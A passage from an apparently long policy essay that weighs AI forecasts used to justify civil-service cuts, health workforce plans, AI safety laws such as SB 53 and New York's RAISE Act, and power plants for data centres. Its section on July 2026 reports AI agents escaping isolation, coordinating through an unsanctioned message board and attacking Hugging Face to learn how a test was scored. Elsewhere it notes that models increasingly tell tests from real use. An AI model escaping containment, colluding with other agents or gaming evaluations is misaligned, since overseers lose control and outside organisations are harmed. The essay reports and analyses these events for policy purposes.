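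The stronger argument is that departments need budget pressure, because one that saves time with AI and keeps all its staff will usually find something else for them to do. Two decades of digitalisation that didn't reduce staff suggest as much. Supporters of a firm target can read the Dutch record as evidence that earlier governments never took the money away. They can also argue that public bodies move so slowly that some may not change until their budgets force them to. Until a minister intervened in October 2026, Britain officially advised staff to keep prompts short and not to thank AI, in order to save energy. Its environment department still had guidance that mentioned Google Bard, a name Google dropped almost three years ago.

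Roche makes the same argument in the remark about capturing the full value of AI, and assumes that announcing the target will itself make chief executives adopt AI. But an agency under pressure may instead leave letters unanswered or hire consultants. Staff shortages can also slow adoption. New Zealand's officials warned that cutting back-office posts could hurt "the uptake of new technology", because the people who install and test new systems work in the back office.

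A government could keep up the pressure to cut posts and avoid some of the risk. It could set a fixed number now for the posts it will cut by abolishing rules and committees, since it can count those in advance. It could make the cuts that depend on AI conditional on a trigger, as in a staged cut. The British Treasury has been more cautious. When it listed £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in October 2026, it mentioned AI in several places but gave no monetary figure for it.

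Judging whether the cuts fit their purpose also requires settling what that purpose is. Van der Burg told van Trigt that the plan is ultimately about whether citizens trust the government to deliver, not about fewer officials or even a lower budget. In an earlier written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said that simpler rules and more efficient agencies would free up capacity for social priorities. In June, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Modernisering van de overheid* (2026) described a lean government that concentrates on what is really needed. These aims compete, and if trust is the goal, shortening queues may help more than cutting the wage bill.

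### When the public uses AI too

A staffing plan that counts only officials' use of AI leaves out the public's use of it. In a study of "agentic flooding" published in August 2026, Chris Schmitz and his co-authors found that most of their 84 cases, from 11 countries, involved chatbots drafting polished, legal-sounding text. With a chatbot, writing a complaint takes much less time and confidence, but an official still has to read it, check the facts and reply.

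The study shows that flooding occurs in a variety of places. A collection of cases can't show how much government work has grown overall, because researchers find the offices that were overwhelmed and miss those that noticed no change. An assessor should therefore ask each agency for its count of claims, complaints and appeals since 2022.

A small increase in work can greatly raise the productivity gain a staffing plan requires. The Dutch government needs a gain of 18.5% to do today's work with 25,000 fewer people. If the work grew by 10%, it would need about 30% (1.10 ÷ 0.844 ≈ 1.30). Blom raised the possibility of such growth under the Dutch plan, saying that AI could lower the number of officials but also create new needs when people use it to file complaints.

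The quickest remedies can harm people with genuine claims. Schmitz and his colleagues warned, for example, that fees may shut them out. Some of the extra requests are also welcome, because they come from people who were always entitled to help but couldn't manage the form. If a chatbot helps a pensioner claim a benefit she has missed for years, the agency has more work, but the policy is working better. A government that planned for fewer claims was relying on some eligible people not applying.

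Officials can use AI to sort and answer the flood, and better systems will make that easier. Simpler rules would help more, because a rule with fewer exceptions gives people less to dispute. This is another reason to put simplification first in the Dutch plan. The cabinet also wants to tighten the freedom of information law because, Van der Burg wrote, many requests are too broad to answer. That would also reduce the work, but it would hurt journalists and citizens who have good reasons to ask.

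### The Dutch and New Zealand arguments, premise by premise

| Premise | Netherlands | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Good for routine letters, questions and checks, weaker for judgment and direct dealings with people | The same |
| Adoption | Uncertain: AI goals due in early 2027, and some organisations have serious problems with old systems | Weak: fragmented digital spending, and a proposal to shrink the agency that leads it |
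| Result | Weak: no estimate of posts saved by AI, and earlier digital projects often added staff | Weak: little detailed modelling of savings or costs in the released papers, and a risk of more contractors |
| Fit | Fair: most measures make sense without AI, but the cabinet hasn't chosen which tasks to drop | Doubtful: the number comes from a share of the population, not from a review of the work |
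| Timing | Weak for 2027, reasonable for 2035 | Weak: nearly 7% more output per person each year, against advice to allow two more years |

Capability is the strongest premise in both countries. The Dutch government has weakened it slightly by choosing to favour Dutch and European suppliers, because few of the best models come from Europe. An assessor should judge the premise by the systems the government is willing to buy.

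The Dutch argument is better than New Zealand's, mainly because it depends less on AI and allows more time. If the cabinet's AI plan in early 2027 names the tasks, the number of posts and the cost, the result premise could move from weak to fair within months. New Zealand's argument depends on AI producing large gains by 2029 in agencies that have barely started using it. A new government could fix the timing by accepting its officials' advice, and the public service would still be smaller in 2031.

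### Fewer health workers than planned in England

In 2023 the National Health Service in England published a workforce plan in which its staff would grow from about 1.4 million in 2021–22 to between 2.2 and 2.3 million in 2036–37. In its ten-year health plan of July 2025, the government said it expected fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected. The health service could employ half a million more people than it did in 2021–22 and still be below the earlier projection, so the new plan does not necessarily mean a cut from 2021–22 levels.

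The promise is still demanding, because the 2023 projection already assumed that each worker would produce 1.5% to 2% more every year, while the health service's productivity grew by about 1% a year before the pandemic. To manage with even fewer people, the service would have to raise productivity faster still or have less illness to treat. The 2025 plan relies on both, through prevention, more care outside hospitals and new technology, including AI "scribes" that listen to consultations and write the notes.

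An error of one percentage point in forecast annual productivity growth matters over ten years. Suppose planners think 2 million staff will be enough in 2035 because productivity will grow by 2% a year. If it grows by 1%, the same care will need 2 million × (1.02 ÷ 1.01)¹⁰, or about 2.2 million people. The plan would be about 200,000 staff short.

Scribes save time, but not yet on that scale. In an evaluation led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, with more than 7,000 patients in London, appointments were about 8% shorter. For a doctor who spends 60% of the week in appointments, that is about 5% of working time. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at UCLA Health in California, one scribe cut the time spent on each note by roughly a tenth and another made no clear difference. A 5% saving equals two or three years of the productivity growth the 2023 plan assumed, but the health service can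 gain it only once.

Ministers promised a new workforce plan that would explain the numbers, and in autumn 2025 the health department asked outside organisations for evidence on its modelling assumptions and the productivity gains it could expect. The department postponed publication from 2025 to spring 2026, and a draft leaked in May 2026. To judge any version, a reader needs the yearly productivity growth it assumes, how much of that growth comes from AI, and the number of staff in each occupation if AI contributes only half as much as assumed.

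The occupation matters because training times differ. Nurses train for about three years, general practitioners for about ten from the start of medical school, and hospital consultants longer. If England trains too few nurses, it can correct the mistake by the early 2030s. A student who enters medical school in 2027 won't be a general practitioner until about 2037, so a mistake about doctors would last well beyond the plan. Following Hinton's advice about radiologists would have caused this kind of mistake.

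Britain has usually filled such gaps by recruiting abroad. The 2025 plan aims to bring overseas recruitment below 10% by 2035, which would leave much less room to do so. Either policy may be right on its own, but together they leave the health service with little protection if the productivity forecast is wrong. A cautious government would keep training doctors at the 2023 rate for now and slow down only when hospitals with AI scribes and other AI tools treat more patients per staff member than similar hospitals without them.

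### Canada, France and Australia

In its November 2025 budget, Canada's government planned to cut the federal public service to about 330,000 people by 2028–29, partly through early retirement. The same budget included more than C$900 million over five years for public AI computing. Most of that money will pay for computers that researchers and companies can also use, so it is not meant for replacing officials. The planned workforce is roughly 10% below the 2023–24 peak of about 368,000, but still larger than in 2019, when it was about 288,000. Ministers can therefore defend the cut as a return towards an earlier size, without claiming that AI will do the departing staff's work. They would need an AI forecast only if they also promised that services would stay the same.

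France, by contrast, has ruled out using AI to replace officials or to make the state's dealings with the public less human, The Straits Times reported. Its government began giving its AI assistant to all public-sector workers in June 2026. France therefore doesn't need to forecast cashable savings, but it has to justify the assistant's cost through better or faster service. It could do that by publishing waiting times and error rates for offices that received the assistant early and for those that received it late.

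In November 2025, Australia's government announced a plan to give every federal public servant access to AI tools. It has also promised that AI will not lead to job losses. This promise has practical value because staff who don't fear for their jobs are more likely to report a tool's faults and to admit which of their tasks it could take over. Australia has reason to want that honesty. Between 2015 and 2019, its automated "Robodebt" scheme unlawfully demanded welfare repayments from more than 400,000 people, based on a crude averaging of their incomes. Officials raised doubts about its legality early on, but the government carried on for years.

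An open-ended promise of this kind also assumes that, however capable AI becomes, there will always be other useful work for people whose tasks disappear. That is easy to believe when savings are 6%. If systems come to handle whole queues of cases, Australia will have to either pay people for work that no longer exists or break the promise. A promise not to dismiss anyone because of AI, which still let the government leave posts empty when people retire, would give staff most of the same security and last longer.

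## Apply the test to regulation and infrastructure

Legislators who expect AI to become very powerful can use that expectation to justify passing a law or blocking one. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expects machines more intelligent than people to wipe out humanity unless governments act together to halt or control their development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance and sees regulators as an obstacle to it. The Distributed AI Research Institute rejects both futures and concentrates on the harm AI already does, especially to marginalised communities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andreessen therefore want opposite policies even though both expect AI to be immensely capable. One text per camp can't show what most of its members think.

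### Laws about models that did not exist yet

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models. An analyst for the California Assembly wrote that it was meant to prevent catastrophes caused by models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the objections. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

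A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Legislators justified the law by the concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any developer of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

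The two bills made different demands, so Newsom had not simply changed his mind about the forecast. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it takes less evidence to justify. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Anthropic's support is only modest evidence of the danger, because the company already published its own framework and had little to lose.

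New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), is almost identical to California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she said it built on California's "as the federal government lags behind". Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state has had little time to prepare. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the oversight office's first full-time appointment in September, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes'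 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. His stated reason, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that AI is advancing towards "systems that could build themselves without human control". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. It would commit them to four aims:

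- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of criminals.

Burnham gave no date for the "dangerous tipping point" he fears, so nobody can check that part of the forecast. His evidence about safety methods is better. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, in which the attackers probably used AI tools. That attack is a good reason for his spending on cyber defence, but it is weak evidence about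 whether AI will escape human control.

### Reasons for delay or fewer rules

American opponents of AI regulation often base their case on the race with China. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. According to the order, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

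The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and put at risk some federal broadband funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous. But a president can't repeal a state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California's law remains in force, New York is registering developers, and a similar Illinois law takes effect in January.

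The European Union has postponed some rules for a different reason. Under its AI Act, companies that sell or use high-risk AI, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, were due to meet strict requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking that date to "the availability of support tools", mainly technical standards explaining how to comply. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new fixed dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

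This argument depends on the standards being ready by the new dates, not on a forecast about AI, and anyone can check it by following the standards' progress. Meanwhile, people turned down for a job or a loan by an AI system will wait 16 more months for the protections. The postponement does not cover the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

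Burnham is also delaying. *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. He can argue that a British law would have little power over laboratories in California, but it could at least cover models sold in Britain. If the tipping point is as close as he fears, a summit in 2027 may come too late.

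### The Collingridge dilemma

Each of these governments faces a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, explain that people have the best chance of shaping a technology's effects when they know least about them. By the time they know more, habits and institutions have grown up around the technology. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that if researchers had tested something like social media on volunteers before it existed, governments could have prepared for its effects instead of trying to catch up.

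They describe two solutions. One is to keep rules flexible. SB 53 does this in part by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, every year from January 2027. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, so the threshold could soon be too high. But the department can only recommend changes, which legislators would then have to pass.

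The other way is to study the technology's effects before it arrives. Rahwan and colleagues had already tried this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. They credit such studies with informing policy recommendations and later laws. But early research can only examine the problems its designers think of. California barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 because of construction zones and a police car holding back traffic, which the experiment had not covered.

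The dilemma doesn't settle whether to act early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the early internet to show that first choices can last for decades. That is a reason to consider safety from the start, but a bad early rule can last just as long.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report treats it as plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

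They also point out that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to find dangerous abilities before release. This weakens the case for delay, because waiting helps only if people learn more in the meantime.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that a "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk. It also calls for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Requiring strong evidence is sensible for a ban, which would be expensive if the danger turned out not to exist.

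Casper and colleagues replied that demanding proof can favour inaction, for several reasons:

- Companies hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, so researchers study them less.
- A system can work well until it fails badly. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart.
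- Industries have used uncertainty to delay rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because people also ask for evidence when an alarm is false. The first reason is much stronger, because if only the companies know what happened, a government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed company ties. The article should have told readers about these ties, although they don't refute its argument.

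The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues mainly defend rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting. Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, accepted in it that evidence can include more than observed harm. He and his colleagues pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, since physicists have a well-tested theory of explosions and nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI escapes control. Still, the report recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so the remaining dispute is about more burdensome rules such as licences and bans.

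Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by how much evidence there is about the capabilities behind them. It says that waiting for conclusive evidence "is not a viable option for severe harms", but also that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. The researchers therefore address some risks now and defer others until more evidence comes in. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time to prepare, as long as safety research speeds up. This plan also relies on a forecast, and it fails if a harm occurs before there is enough evidence to act on.

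The evidence an agency receives also depends on who submits it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, found that universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters. Some commenters used their evidence to narrow the options to a policy they already supported. An agency that relies on comments should therefore look for evidence about the options nobody has lobbied for.

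### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University question the forecast itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They are sceptical of drastic steps such as restricting who may have powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer resilience, for example through better defences and closer monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. In their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, they rejected estimates of the probability of catastrophe because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

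Their argument relies on slow adoption. Evidence from offices, schools and ministries mostly supports it, since AI capabilities have improved much faster than results there. But slow adoption doesn't protect against an accident inside an AI company, which uses its newest models before any customer has them.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

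In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to obtain or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In February it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. In May, as Bommasani and colleagues describe, it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary.

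The trigger has to leave enough time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a company needs a year to build them, and the dangerous ability grows at the same rate as time horizons. At METR's latest doubling time, the company has to start work when the model reaches a tenth of the dangerous level, compared with nearly a third at the older, slower rate.

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company chooses its own threshold, runs most of its own tests and can change its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, partly because it thought pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and justify important changes within 30 days, but it doesn't set the threshold.

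### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

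This is good evidence for one part of the earlier warnings. Agents escaped the environment their developer had put them in, cooperated, and attacked an outside organisation without being told to. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 could fairly say that nothing like this had happened.

The attack is much weaker evidence for the rest. Nobody died, and the agents were looking for a scoring rule, not trying to seize power. They were also taking a hacking test, so their assigned task called for the same skills as the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably see the episode as a security failure that better isolation will fix. That reading will become harder to defend if similar break-ins continue after developers have improved their containment. The attack also doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented it.

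The episode also exposed a weakness in SB 53, which was already in force. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualifies. Legislators wrote the definition before anyone had seen such an attack, as Collingridge would have expected. They should now expand it to include serious escapes that injure nobody. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

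### One rule and one delay, premise by premise

The table compares the case for disclosure laws like SB 53 with the case for overriding them.

| Premise | "Make the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents now" | "Block state AI laws so that America beats China" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Good for escapes and hacking, uncertain for mass casualties | Good: AI is likely to matter greatly to economies and armies |
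| Adoption | Met: developers already use their newest agents themselves | Weak: nobody has shown that these laws slow developers down |
| Result | Uncertain: reports help only if the definitions catch the right events and officials act on them | Weak: America's lead also depends on chips, money and researchers |
| Fit | Fair: the information is useful even if the worst forecasts are wrong, but foreign developers may escape the rule | Weak: a single federal standard would end the patchwork without ending the rules |
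| Timing | Good: a law takes a year or more to pass, and AI changes within months | Doubtful: a short delay would have to do lasting harm |

Suppose ten companies each spend $5 million a year complying with a disclosure law, $50 million in total. To cover that cost, the law would have to prevent one incident causing $1 billion in damage, SB 53's minimum, every 20 years, or one $100 billion disaster every 2,000 years. These compliance figures are invented, but a legislator could ask companies for the real ones and repeat the calculation.

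The case for the law would also be stronger if more people could learn from the reports. Both states exempt them from public-records laws, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Some secrecy protects security, but a law meant to produce evidence should let independent researchers see more of it.

Supporters of a federal override have a fair complaint about conflicting rules, since a developer has 15 days to report an incident in one state and 72 hours in another. SB 53 already provides a partial remedy. It lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and Congress could pass such a standard now.

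The race argument is much stronger against a pause than against a disclosure law. If America stopped all training for a year while China continued at the recent pace, the time horizons of Chinese models could grow roughly tenfold. A disclosure law that delayed each release by two weeks would reduce a six-month lead to about five and a half months. American companies released the strongest public models of 2026 with SB 53 in force, which suggests the actual delay from such a law is small.

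### Power stations for data centres

Expected AI demand also influences what infrastructure governments approve. In 2022 Georgia Power, the state's main electricity company, forecast that peak winter demand would grow by about 400 megawatts by 2030–31. In October 2023 it raised the figure to 6,600 megawatts, mostly because of data centres and new factories. In December 2025 the state's elected utility regulators approved almost 10,000 megawatts of new capacity. The regulators' staff had warned that much of the demand was speculative, and estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades.

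Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity within a decade. By 2010 data centres used about 2%. But their use tripled from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Georgia Power's 2022 forecast of electricity demand was far too low, so distrusting every high forecast in Georgia would have been a mistake.

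A better test is whether companies will sign a contract. In Ohio, companies had asked the utility AEP Ohio to connect about 30,000 megawatts of data centres. In July 2025 state regulators ruled that large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The requests then fell to about 13,000 megawatts. Some developers had probably asked several utilities to supply the same data centre, though others may have moved genuine projects to states with easier terms.

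The contract also determines who pays if demand falls short. Suppose a new plant costs $400 million a year and data centres use only half of what they requested. Without a minimum payment, a utility with two million other customers would have to collect $200 million a year from them, or $100 each. With Ohio's 85% rule, the data centres pay $340 million and the other customers pay $30 each.

People also suffer if there is too little supply. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, when PJM's auction fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target. Households pay that price whether or not they use AI, and they face a greater risk of power cuts on the coldest days. New factories may have to wait longer for a connection.

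A regulator therefore needs to compare a new plant with other responses. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76,000 megawatts of new demand from large users if those users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at the times of greatest strain. The estimate leaves out limits on local power lines, but even a fraction of that capacity would give regulators time to see which data centres are built.

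*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) warns that investment in AI can grow faster than the productivity it is supposed to bring. The paper is conceptual and does not forecast power demand, but its warning matters for a power plant that will run for 40 years. Data centres will keep buying the plant's electricity only if their customers keep finding AI worth paying for. The case for the plant therefore depends on how widely people use AI and what they gain from it, as well as on what the models can do.

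### "AI will solve climate change"

Some people use future AI to excuse the emissions from that electricity. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, claim it will solve climate change. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

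The claim has some support. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that existing AI applications, if widely adopted, could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, for instance by running power grids and factories more efficiently. That is more than four times the 0.3 billion tonnes or so it expected data centres to cause that year, but only about 5% of energy-related emissions, and the agency saw no momentum towards the adoption required. Future AI might cut emissions much more by inventing cheaper batteries or reactors, though people would still have to build them.

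Schmidt's argument fails mainly on timing, because carbon dioxide accumulates. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so ten years at the present rate add about 0.18°C. A clean-energy breakthrough in 2036 would stop further emissions but leave that warming in place. Even at $100 a tonne, far below today's price for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, removing the 400 billion tonnes afterwards would cost $40 trillion.

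Promises of carbon removal have already had a similar effect, according to Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson in *Nature Climate Change* (2020). They traced climate targets and technologies since the early 1990s and argued that a series of promised technologies, most recently large-scale removal, let governments keep ambitious targets while postponing emissions cuts. Their account of how politicians used the promises is persuasive, but it can't show how much governments would otherwise have cut.

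Experiments on individuals give mixed results. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that Americans who read about carbon removal felt less threatened by climate change, and so became somewhat less willing to support emission cuts. Mathew Austin and Benjamin Converse (2021) found little sign that learning about climate engineering weakened people's commitment. Nobody seems to have run the same test about AI, though it would be cheap.

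Fit is weak too, because governments can pay for AI research on batteries and make data centres run on clean power in the same budget. If the research succeeds, the country will have spent more than it needed to on early emissions cuts, but it will already have made those cuts if the research fails.
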